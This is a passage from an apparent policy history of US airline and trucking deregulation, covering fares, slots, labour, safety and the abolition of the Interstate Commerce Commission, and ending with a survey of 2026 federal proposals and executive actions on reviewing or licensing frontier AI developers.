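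Landing slots resembled the old certificates more closely, because the government created them. At four crowded airports in New York, Washington and Chicago, an airline needed a slot for each takeoff or landing. In 1985 the government let airlines trade these slots, but first gave most of them to the airlines already using them, much as Congress had given out routes in 1938. An established airline could then outbid a newcomer just to stop it from getting a slot. Airlines had to use each slot on 80 percent of days, but an airline with many slots could rotate its flights among them and leave a fifth of the slots unused each day.

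GAO reported in 1999 that established airlines had increased their slot holdings at these four airports, while airlines founded after 1978 still had few. It also found that fares at ten airports with limited access were consistently higher than at others of similar size. At some of the ten, a shortage of gates limited access. Established airlines had often bought the bonds that paid for new terminals and received preferential use of the gates in return. When a change in financing rules reduced this preference at some airports, competition there increased.

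### Cutting fares before a competitor arrives

An established airline can also respond to a newcomer by cutting its own fares. In the 1990s, new airlines complained that established airlines responded very aggressively at hubs. The Transportation Research Board's *Airline Competition at Hub Airports and Complaints of Unfair Conduct* describes how these complaints led the Department of Transportation to propose criteria for identifying and acting against unfair conduct. It is hard to tell a fair response from an attempt to drive a competitor out, because competition should also lower fares.

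Goolsbee and Syverson (2005), in *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, studied what airlines do before a competitor starts flying a route. For example, Southwest already served Cleveland when it began flying from Washington Dulles in October 2006, but at first it did not fly between the two. United and Continental, which did, could see that it might start soon. Goolsbee and Syverson examined similar situations between 1993 and 2004. Once Southwest served both airports, its chance of starting the route in a given quarter was 18.5 percent, about 70 times as high as when it served only one.

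"How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry? Evidence from the Major Airlines" compares fares on 704 routes that Southwest threatened to enter with fares two to three years before the threat. Established airlines were charging 17 percent less by the time Southwest served both airports on a route, 21 percent less when it began flying the route, and eventually more than 29 percent less. More than half of the fall therefore came before Southwest began flying the route. The airlines did not make similar cuts on their other routes from the same airports, so lower local costs do not explain the fall.

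It is less clear whether the incumbents were trying to keep Southwest out. They added few or no seats, though adding seats might have made the routes look unprofitable to Southwest. Where Southwest was certain to enter, they seemed to wait before cutting fares, which suggests that they cut fares elsewhere to deter entry, but there were too few of these cases to be sure. Southwest was flying 533 of the 704 routes by the end of 2004, so any attempt to keep it out mostly failed.

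These results still support part of the idea of a contestable market. The threat of competition did lower fares, but it came from a large, low-cost airline that already had staff and gates at both ends of the route. Most research on ordinary potential competitors has found only a modest effect.

The Department of Transportation's *Statement of the Secretary of Transportation*, from the Clinton years, estimated that low-cost airlines saved travellers $6.3 billion a year. In cities they served, the average one-way ticket was $54 cheaper, or $70 cheaper in major hub cities. Their costs were far below those of the older airlines, yet their market share had reached only about a quarter by 2011. Borenstein and Rose called their high failure rate puzzling given this cost advantage. As these airlines grew, fare differences between airports narrowed, and by 2011 they were about as small as in 1980.

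### Small towns

Congress's earlier subsidies for small towns became the Essential Air Service programme. It paid airlines to fly at least twice a day to about 150 communities, according to Brookings' *The Fare Skies* (1997). The programme was supposed to end in the 1980s, but politicians have kept it going.

In 1975 the airlines' trade association predicted that subsidies would pass $1 billion a year. The programme cost roughly half a billion dollars a year in the mid-2020s, which is less than $100 million in 1975 money. The association was partly right that routes would disappear, because airlines that reorganised around hubs dropped nonstop flights between smaller cities. But the number of routes nationwide with nonstop service rose by more than 60 percent between 1984 and 2011.

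Someone in a small town was therefore more likely to fly to a hub and change planes there. Reason's *Plane Truth* (1992) cites figures from Elizabeth Bailey, a former member of the Board, to argue that small cities gained flights and could reach more destinations through hubs. Flight counts somewhat overstate the gain, since two flights in a small propeller plane may carry fewer people than the one jet flight they replaced. From the late 1990s, regional jets with fewer than 100 seats restored some direct links. About a quarter of regional jet flights in July 2011 were on routes that had no nonstop service in July 1997.

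### Workers and bankruptcies

Robson's prediction that airlines would need more workers proved right for the industry as a whole. Employment grew by 25 percent, or about 100,000 jobs, according to Reason's *Friendly Skies*. But pay suffered, as the unions had predicted. Most studies put the loss at 10 to 15 percent of wages, and some found that it grew over time. Congress never funded the payments it had promised workers.

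The worst cuts came through the bankruptcy courts, which could impose new wages and work rules. Between 2002 and 2005, USAir, United, Northwest and Delta all filed for bankruptcy after winning concessions from their workers, and then won more. Of the six largest airlines in 2011, only Southwest had never filed.

Passengers lost much less, because a bankrupt airline usually kept flying, and when it cut flights, other airlines added their own. Borenstein and Rose had found in earlier work that a bankruptcy did not measurably change the total number of flights at small or large airports. At medium-sized airports, the total fell by less than half the number of flights the bankrupt airline had offered.

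Airlines' losses can be explained without assuming that competition among them is bound to destroy itself, although these failures resemble the destructive competition that Congress feared in 1938. Borenstein and Rose showed with a simple model that changes in demand and fuel prices could produce profits and losses about as large as the real ones if airlines were slow to adjust their costs and fares. Airlines lost more than $27 billion in 2005 alone, but investors kept funding them, and the industry complained far more often of too much capital than of too little.

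### Safety

The Federal Aviation Administration continued to certify aircraft, crews and maintenance after 1978. Accident rates kept falling, and Borenstein and Rose found no evidence that airlines had become less careful, as opponents of the law had feared they would.

Falling accident rates, like falling fares, do not by themselves show the effect of deregulation, because better aircraft would have reduced accidents anyway. More detailed research gives some grounds for caution. One study found that engines went somewhat longer between overhauls after deregulation, and others found that an airline's finances may affect its safety record, especially if the airline is small. But the studies as a whole did not find that flying had become less safe than it would have been without deregulation.

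Airlines also have a commercial reason to avoid accidents, though its strength is disputed. In Morrison and Winston's model, travellers treated a fatal accident in the previous six months as equivalent to an extra $78 on the round-trip fare. Other research found that most accidents had little or no measurable effect on later demand. ValuJet, a low-cost airline, was an exception. It lost a quarter of its market value in the month after its 1996 crash in Florida, and later took the name of an airline it had bought, AirTran.

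In January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. It was the first major fatal crash of an American passenger airline since 2009. That interval, in an industry with open entry and repeated bankruptcies, is good evidence that a country can end economic licensing without making flying more dangerous. Congress kept the safety licences, however, so the interval doesn't show what would have happened without them.

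### The case for renewed regulation

In his 2023 book *Why Flying Is Miserable*, Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, makes a strong case for regulating airlines again. He treats air travel as infrastructure that the whole country depends on. In his account, deregulation led first to price wars and bankruptcies and then to a few dominant airlines, while many smaller cities lost service. The government still had to rescue the industry, with $5 billion in cash after the September 2001 attacks and more than $50 billion in grants and loans during the pandemic. He wants rules that would protect service to smaller cities, end the cycle of bankruptcies and bailouts, and make prices fairer and clearer.

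Later events support part of his account. Delta merged with Northwest, United with Continental, Southwest with AirTran and American with US Airways, and by the mid-2020s the four resulting airlines carried more than two-thirds of domestic traffic. Low-cost airlines also struggled. In January 2024 a federal judge blocked JetBlue from buying Spirit, because travellers who relied on Spirit's low fares would have lost them. Spirit remained independent but unprofitable, and it filed for bankruptcy that November and again in August 2025.

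Defenders of deregulation can answer that the Board did not prevent these problems either. It had let airlines abandon many smaller places, and airlines still lost money in bad years. Bailouts also depend on what Congress decides in a crisis. Borenstein and Rose wondered whether regulated airlines would have persuaded the government to raise fares after September 2001, even though they had far too many seats. In that case passengers would have paid for the rescue instead of taxpayers.

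Borenstein and Rose concluded that there was "little reason to second-guess airline deregulation", though their data ended in 2011, before the last of the large mergers. They thought stricter merger policy and better use of crowded airports would help passengers more than a return to regulated fares. The Consumer Federation of America's *Freeing Public Policy from the Deregulation Debate* found overwhelming evidence that airlines could abuse their market power, but it did not support restoring the old controls on prices and quantities either.

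Some of Sitaraman's aims do not require entry control. A government can pay for flights to a small town, require airlines to show full ticket prices, or take unused slots from airlines without deciding whether the public needs another airline. Entry control would be harder to avoid if the government also wanted fares on busy routes to subsidize quiet ones, since new airlines would choose the busy routes. Even a disappointed reformer, writing in The American Prospect (1992), thought the deregulators had been right that airline managers understood what passengers wanted better than officials in Washington did.

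## Trucking after 1980

The Interstate Commerce Commission licensed about 17,000 truckers in 1980 and more than 40,000 by 1990, according to Moore. Rose (1988), in *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation*, counted 16,000 firms in 1975 and over 33,000 in 1985. Before that, the number had fallen gradually for four decades.

Applications began to rise before President Carter signed the Motor Carrier Act, three-quarters of the way through fiscal 1980. Truckers filed 6,746 in fiscal 1976 and 22,235 in fiscal 1980. The Commission had also started to ease entry before the Act. It soon granted more than 95 percent of applications, and established truckers largely stopped objecting. In fiscal 1987, they protested only 56 of the more than 9,500 applications filed.

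Many of the new companies had already worked in trucking as owner-drivers, farm haulers or companies carrying their own goods. Most now carried full truckloads, which needed no network of terminals. The number of companies that combined small shipments fell, but the survivors moved into one another's territories, so a customer could still have more of them to choose from than before.

Failures rose too. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Complete Trucking Deregulation* (1986) reports that 67 intercity trucking companies closed in 1979, 125 in 1980 and 549 in 1984. The recession explains some of the early closures. Mabley and Strack, two former Commission analysts, noted in 1982 that trucks were carrying about a third less intercity freight than at the 1979 peak. But the economy was growing quickly by 1984, so competition probably caused many of that year's failures. The 549 closures were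 still fewer than 2 for every 100 general freight carriers.

### The Commission in court

Congress had left the Commission in charge of entry, and people soon disagreed about whether it was carrying out the law. In 1981 President Reagan made Reese Taylor, a former Nevada utility regulator with Teamsters support, the Commission's chairman. Reformers thought he was slowing the opening of the industry, while Taylor maintained that the Commission should follow the statute and not go beyond it. Both sides could quote the Act, which told the Commission to promote competition and also to stay within its powers. That November the Joint Economic Committee held a hearing called *Trucking Deregulation: Is It Happening?* It was too early to settle the matter with figures, and in June Eschwege (1981), in *Status and Impact of the Motor Carrier Act of 1980*, had warned the Senate against drawing firm conclusions.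 The later count of truckers suggests that entry stayed open under Taylor.

Established truckers and the Teamsters had the opposite complaint, that the Commission was giving newcomers too much. In December 1980 the Commission had told applicants to ask for broad licences. An applicant who wanted to haul two products generally had to request a whole class of goods, and a licence had to cover at least a county. The Commission hoped to stop competitors from using the threat of a long, expensive case to make applicants narrow their requests.

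In the Fifth Circuit's *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1981), Judge Alvin Rubin acknowledged that the industry had bullied applicants, but he ruled that the Commission had gone too far in broadening licences. Congress had kept the fitness test, which required a trucker to be fit, willing and able to provide the particular service its licence covered. Liquids in bulk need tank trucks, which many general freight companies did not own, so the Commission could not add bulk freight to every general licence. It also could not add household moves without some evidence that the trucker could do them. Rubin did allow the Commission to insist on licences covering a whole county.

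The Commission left its rules in place. In February 1982 the Fifth Circuit's second ruling in *American Trucking Associations* (1982) ordered the Commission to comply with the first. By then the Commission had issued 5,000 more certificates and permits, and household movers listed 62 that appeared to violate the first decision. The Commission proposed new rules about a year and a half later, after the Teamsters had asked the court to hold it in contempt. The Fifth Circuit's third ruling in *American Trucking Associations* (1985) struck down parts of the new rules as well.

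The established truckers won these rulings largely because of the fitness test. Families had good reason to want a mover that knew how to pack furniture, but existing movers also stood to gain from having fewer competitors. The fitness test was still much easier to satisfy than the old need test. An applicant could answer a fitness objection by buying a tank truck, or in some cases by pointing to its past work, but no purchase could have answered the old objection that enough truckers already served the route.

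### What happened to freight rates

Nobody kept a general index of trucking rates, and the published rates became a poor guide once truckers began offering individual discounts, so Moore surveyed shippers. According to the Heritage Foundation, he found that deregulation had lowered the rates they paid by 11 to 25 percent between 1977, when the Commission began its reforms, and 1983. Such a survey can't easily separate the effect of deregulation from that of the recession, because truckers with empty trailers would probably have cut some rates under the old law too.

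In a 1991 paper, John Ying and Theodore Keeler, the economist who had estimated unregulated air fares, tried to separate the effect of reform on trucking rates from that of the recession. Using data on individual general freight carriers and adjusting for differences in costs and demand, they estimated that reform had reduced rates by 15 to 20 percent by 1983 and by 25 to 35 percent by 1985. The effect kept growing after the recession ended, so weak demand is unlikely to explain most of it.

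The table compares these estimates with simpler measures.

| Measure | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's survey of shippers | 1977–83 | 11–25% |
| Ying and Keeler's estimate of the effect of reform | To 1985 | 25–35% |
| Average rates after inflation, from Rose | 1975–85 | Nearly 20% |
| Revenue per ton on full truckloads, from Moore | 1979–80 to 1986 | 22% |

The last two rows do not show what rates would have been without reform. Revenue per ton can also fall because trucks carry different goods or make shorter trips. But all four measures changed in the same direction, by amounts similar to the fall in rates for exempt poultry and frozen food in the 1950s.

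Texas kept strict control of trucking within the state after 1980, which allows another comparison. In 1985 it cost $612 to send a truckload of laundry detergent 243 miles from Dallas to Houston, but $375 to send the same load 275 miles from Dallas to Tulsa, Oklahoma. The regulated trip within Texas cost about 85 percent more per mile. This is only one pair of routes, and one of them may have offered better return loads.

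*The Economic Effects of Surface Freight Deregulation* (1990), by Clifford Winston and three co-authors, used a model of how shippers chose between trucks and railroads in 1977 to estimate how much better off those shippers would have been with the rates and service that followed deregulation. In a 1993 review, Winston put customers' gain from trucking reform at $15.4 billion a year in 1990 dollars, and truckers' loss of profits at $4.8 billion. Most of the customers' gain therefore came from sources other than lower trucking profits, such as fuller trucks, more direct routes and lower labour costs.

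Moore cites a much larger estimate, that better rail and truck service had cut the cost of holding and moving goods by about $62 billion by 1987. More reliable deliveries did let factories keep fewer parts in stock. But interest rates had also fallen by more than half since 1981, which made stock cheaper to hold, and companies were getting better at tracking it with computers. The Department of Transportation's review lowered the estimate to between $38 billion and $56 billion.

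Small towns did not suffer the general loss of service that opponents of reform had predicted. In yearly surveys of rural shippers, the share reporting worse service never exceeded 4.2 percent, and in 1985 it was only 2 percent. Another survey for the Department of Transportation found that small shippers had seen the greatest improvement. These surveys recorded shippers' opinions and may have missed businesses that had closed or moved away. They are still better evidence than Congress had in 1980, when both sides were mostly guessing about small towns.

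### Who lost the rent

Opening the industry also tested who had been receiving the rent from entry control, because they should have become worse off.

Owners of operating rights lost first, because rights that had sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars became almost worthless once the Commission would grant new ones cheaply. In December 1980 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, told truckers to write off any remaining book value of their interstate rights. Congress reduced the loss in 1981 by letting truckers deduct the cost of the rights from taxable income over five years. A company that had paid $200,000 for a right could save up to $92,000 in tax at the 46 percent corporate rate of the time.

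These write-offs fell on truckers that had bought their rights. A company that had sold its rights in 1976 kept the money, and a company that still held rights it had received for free in 1935 had little or nothing to write off, although it also lost its protection. The write-offs therefore do not measure the total rent.

Share prices give a broader measure. Rose used their reaction to announcements about deregulation to estimate that owners lost 8 to 19 percent of company value. *The Impact of the Motor Carrier Act of 1980* found no significant effect on investors when Congress passed the law. The two results may be compatible because share prices respond to surprises. By mid-1980 the Commission had been easing entry for several years and the House had passed its bill by a wide margin, so a study of the law's passage alone could miss losses that investors had already expected.

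Later results are also mixed. Nelly and Taylor, in *The Process Of Post Regulatory Changes And Industry Development*, found that shareholders in established truckers did not earn lower returns as new companies went public. But these established companies' profit margins tended to fall. Returns can hold steady while margins fall if the share price drops early and investors then earn an ordinary return on the lower price.

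Union drivers lost more of the rent than owners did. Rose (1987), in *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation*, found that union drivers earned 50 percent more than nonunion drivers before deregulation and less than 30 percent more afterward. Rose estimated their total loss at $950 million to $1.6 billion a year and concluded that union members had received most of the rent.

She found no significant effect on nonunion drivers or on truck drivers outside the regulated industry. If a general fall in demand for drivers had caused the drop in union pay, these drivers' pay should have fallen too. Entry control had raised pay for union drivers at protected companies rather than for truck drivers in general.

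Many union members also lost their jobs. Moore reports that the unionised share of trucking workers fell from around 60 percent in the late 1970s to 28 percent in 1985. In June 1981 the Teamsters told Congress that deregulation was the main reason about 100,000 of their members had lost their jobs. GAO agreed that the law sped up the union's decline but questioned the estimate because of flaws in the union's method. In a separate analysis of unemployment from 1972 to 1981, GAO blamed the weak economy for most of the recent rise in trucking unemployment and found that reform played only a minor part. But its data covered little more than a year under the new law, and union companies kept closing for decades. Yellow, one of the largest, shut down in 2023 with about 30,000 workers.

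### Drivers' pay and hours

Michael Belzer, a labour researcher and former truck driver, made the best-known case against trucking deregulation in *Paying the Toll*, a report for the Economic Policy Institute, and then in his 2000 book *Sweatshops on Wheels*. He argued that customers had gained largely at drivers' expense. By his account, drivers' average yearly earnings fell by about 30 percent after inflation between 1977 and 1995, and many long-haul drivers worked more than 60 hours a week.

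The way companies pay drivers helps explain their long hours. Long-haul drivers usually earn a fixed amount per mile, and federal overtime law exempts most drivers who work for interstate trucking companies. A driver who waits four hours at a warehouse may earn little or nothing for that time. The warehouse has little reason to hurry, and the driver has to drive more miles to make up the money. When trucking companies compete hard for customers, no single company can easily charge for the delay.

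Large companies that haul full truckloads also have trouble keeping drivers. Their yearly turnover averaged 94 percent between 1995 and 2017, according to the American Trucking Associations, the industry's main trade group. At that rate, a company with 1,000 drivers has to hire about 940 replacements a year. Many of the drivers who leave take a job with another trucking company rather than leave the occupation. In 2019, the economists Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco found that the job market for drivers worked about as well as those for other blue-collar jobs. Turnover was much lower at companies that carried small shipments, where drivers were better paid and more often slept at home.

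Rose's findings weaken part of Belzer's case. If much of the old union wage was rent, customers had been paying it through higher freight rates, and other drivers could not get the same pay because the Commission kept their employers out of the market. Many other American workers without college degrees also lost ground in those years, so deregulation did not cause all of the fall in drivers' earnings. These points are weaker against his complaint about hours, because a driver who waits unpaid at a warehouse is not giving up a monopoly wage. Congress could require pay for waiting time, or extend overtime pay to drivers, without limiting the number of trucking companies.

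### Safety

The accident rate for trucks barely changed in the first three years after the law. In 1984 it rose by about 18 percent, the largest increase since 1967, and some people called for the Commission to control entry more tightly again. But Moore cites federal figures showing that the rate of fatal truck accidents per mile fell by 40 percent between 1978 and 1989.

But deaths per mile driven in all kinds of vehicles fell by about a third over the same years, so most of the improvement for trucks probably had causes unrelated to trucking law. Arizona gives a better comparison because it deregulated trucking within the state in 1981. Its accident rates followed the same trend as those of other western states. A California study also found that safety depended closely on the number of inspections and not on economic regulation.

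Belzer worried that poorly paid drivers would have more accidents because they worked when tired and companies could not keep experienced people. The experience of J.B. Hunt, a large truckload company, gives this some support. It raised its drivers' pay by more than a third in 1997, and it then had less turnover and fewer crashes. It also began hiring more experienced drivers, so pay may have improved safety partly by attracting better applicants. So although accident rates were falling, they might have fallen somewhat faster if drivers had been paid more.

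### The end of state controls and the Commission

About 40 states still regulated trucking within their borders in the mid-1980s. In August 1994 Congress passed a law that barred states from regulating truckers' prices, routes and services beginning in January 1995, though they could still enforce safety and insurance rules. After that, Texas could no longer protect the high rate between Dallas and Houston.

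That same month Congress ended the federal need test for most freight and freed truckers from filing most of their rates. The filings had long since stopped being useful. Truckers submitted 1.2 million in fiscal 1987, and hardly anyone read them. Congress also asked for studies of what the Commission still did. The Department of Transportation (1995) replied that the remaining economic regulation of surface freight burdened the public and recommended further cuts.

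Congress abolished the 108-year-old Commission in December 1995. A new Surface Transportation Board took over the remaining railroad regulation and a few trucking matters, and the Department of Transportation became responsible for licensing truckers. The Board ended antitrust immunity for trucking rate bureaus at the start of 2008, so the last part of the old joint pricing system lasted more than a decade longer than entry control.

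### What a new trucker must show today

A company that wants to haul other people's freight across state lines now registers with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, part of the Department of Transportation. It pays $300, names an agent in each state who can receive legal papers, and proves that it has insurance. Large trucks carrying ordinary freight need at least $750,000 of coverage, the amount Congress set in 1980, and those carrying dangerous goods need more. The company must also be willing and able to follow the rules on drivers' hours, drug testing, vehicle maintenance and driver licensing.

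The agency publishes the application, and competitors can still object. But the statute lets the agency hear a complaint only on the ground that the company fails, or will fail, to follow these rules. An established trucker can object that an applicant has no insurance or is hiding a bad safety record, but not that the route already has enough trucks.

Much of the checking happens after the company has started work. The agency monitors a new trucking company for 18 months and is supposed to audit its safety records within the first 12. A company automatically fails the audit for certain serious violations, such as having no drug-testing programme. In 2012 Congress told the agency to make new applicants pass a written test on the safety rules, but more than a decade later the agency had not done so.

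In 2025 and 2026, truckers' associations and federal officials complained that the registration rules were too lax. Almost anyone could register online for a few hundred dollars and operate for months before an inspector looked at the company's records. Their main worry was "chameleon carriers", companies that close after accidents, fines or a shutdown order and reopen under a new name. The owner may keep the same trucks, drivers and address but register through a relative, and the new company starts with a clean record. Some people also sell old registrations that have no violations. Buyers pay for the clean history, whereas buyers of operating rights in the 1970s paid for protection from competitors.

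For a 2012 report, GAO searched for new applicants whose details matched those of older companies with a motive to hide. It found 1,136 in 2010, up from 759 in 2005. Eighteen percent of the applicants it flagged from 2005 to 2010 were later involved in severe crashes, compared with 6 percent of other new applicants. A match did not prove that a company was evading the rules, since an honest owner may also reopen a business at the same address. But the difference in crashes suggests that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration could have used these matches to decide whom to investigate first. At the time, it thoroughly checked only applicants that carried passengers or household goods, about 2 percent of the total.

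These are failures of the fitness test, and a need test would be a poor remedy. A regulator can't find out who owned an applicant's last company by counting the truckers already on a route. An inspector could learn more by checking the owner's name, the trucks' serial numbers and the insurance history before the company carries its first load. These checks would cost money and delay honest applicants, most of whom run only a few trucks.

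## What proposals to license frontier AI developers would require

In early December 2026, no federal statute required a company to get permission before it trained or released an AI model. State laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly required frontier AI developers to disclose what they were doing. The White House ran an officially voluntary review. Members of Congress had proposed stronger measures, from emergency powers to an outright ban, and one senator's bill would create a licence in the full sense.

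Most of these measures apply to individual models. An airline with a permanent certificate could fly its route for decades without reapplying, but a developer that needed approval for each new model might have to apply several times a year.

### The proposals of 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency would set safety standards and could take away the licence of a company that broke them. Altman also wanted independent auditors to check whether models met the standards.

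That July, Markus Anderljung and co-authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies set out a fuller plan in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wanted governments to set safety standards, make developers of the most capable models register and report on their work, and give a regulator a way to enforce the standards. One option was to require a licence either to release a model or to train it. Before release, a developer would assess the model's dangers and let outside experts examine it.

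Both plans would test a developer's fitness, and neither included a need test.

Interest in licensing then faded in Washington. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes how the federal government came to worry more about overregulation and opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Still, in 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before developers could sell them. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the programme would be mandatory for any developer whose systems crossed a set level of computing power.

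### The White House order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before giving it to a first group of trusted partners, which the government helps choose. According to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

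Developers take part voluntarily. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It sets no standard that a model must pass, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and the public lost access to both. Four House members from both parties wrote to the department to ask about its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). On June 26, OpenAI announced that it was releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

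*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events turned a voluntary review into a licence. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but says that other developers took the action as a threat. The argument has some force, since OpenAI waited for approval that no law required. However, two cases do not show that every developer must wait, and OpenAI's delay lasted only 12 days.

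Developers also cannot look up the rules, because the administration finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, several senators asked in a letter (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) which officials would decide on a model's release and under what law. The Civil Aeronautics Board, by contrast, held public hearings and gave written reasons for its decisions.

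In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a separate voluntary accord with the White House. They later agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, it should have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish.

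### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the work on the main House bill, H.R. 9925. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists no later action.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to any company that has used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model, or has started to train one on that scale. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, released in 2022, would take nine or ten months to reach that threshold if each performed 400 trillion operations a second. Larger companies have more duties, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

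| Tier | Revenue over the past 36 months | AI spending over the past 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Keep a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety measures |

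A company enters a higher tier only if it passes both the revenue and the spending figures. Suppose a new company spends $2 billion in three years, trains a model above the threshold, and earns only $40 million. It stays in the lowest tier, although its model could be as dangerous as one from a company with a hundred times the revenue. A statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte) defends tying the rules to spending on the grounds that this lets smaller companies avoid federal red tape. The Commerce official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

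The bill would license the outside organisations that assess the very large developers, but no developer would need a licence. Such an organisation would have to prove that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

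A model meets the standard for these assessments if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out an act such as a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control.

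If the outside organisation decides that such a risk is imminent, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. Normally the developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, so the two orders together could stop a model for 135 days. After that, the Secretary would need a new finding to renew the restriction.

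The developer can ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day.

The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the export controls in June, because officials could have given a different reason for them.

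As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI. Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised bill would no longer override stronger state laws. It would let the government block dangerous models but would not set binding federal safety standards.

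### Approval before release

In early December, Hashim and colleagues compared Trahan's revised bill with two others. They described only one of the three, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, as a full licensing regime. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model and, like the FRONTIER Act, would have independent organisations verify the models. Hashim and colleagues thought the bill would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.

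The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democratic Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy. They had earlier released an outline on November 19, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government staff would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

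The difference between a licence and a power to block matters most when the agency does nothing. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, and an understaffed agency has not made a decision by September. If the developer needs a licence, it is still waiting, unless the law makes approval automatic after a deadline, as Congress did for domestic air routes in 1978. If the agency has only a power to block, the developer could have released the model in March. The SAFE AI Act falls between the two, because the Secretary has to act to block a model, but a slow government test could also delay its release.

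The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models improve or how much it puts into developing them. The center could require a certain amount of human oversight too, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim considered this delay the Act's biggest problem, because AI is advancing so quickly.

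A third group, in the Senate, has been negotiating since at least September. Its members are John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the senators wanted to give developers a "duty of care", a legal responsibility to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

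The government could also block certain models, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. According to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the senators had not published the bill's text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. Their draft would override state AI laws.

### Disclosure laws, and a proposed ban

California's governor signed the first of the three state laws in September 2025. It applies mainly to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model they release, and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026. Developers can be penalized for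 breaking these laws, but they do not need permission first.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have created similar duties nationally. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft also covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue and would have required them to publish a safety report before releasing a new frontier model. Other provisions dealt with workers, cybersecurity and research.

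The most disputed clause of the draft Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding the states a "non-starter". Obernolte and Trahan then wrote the narrower FRONTIER Act.

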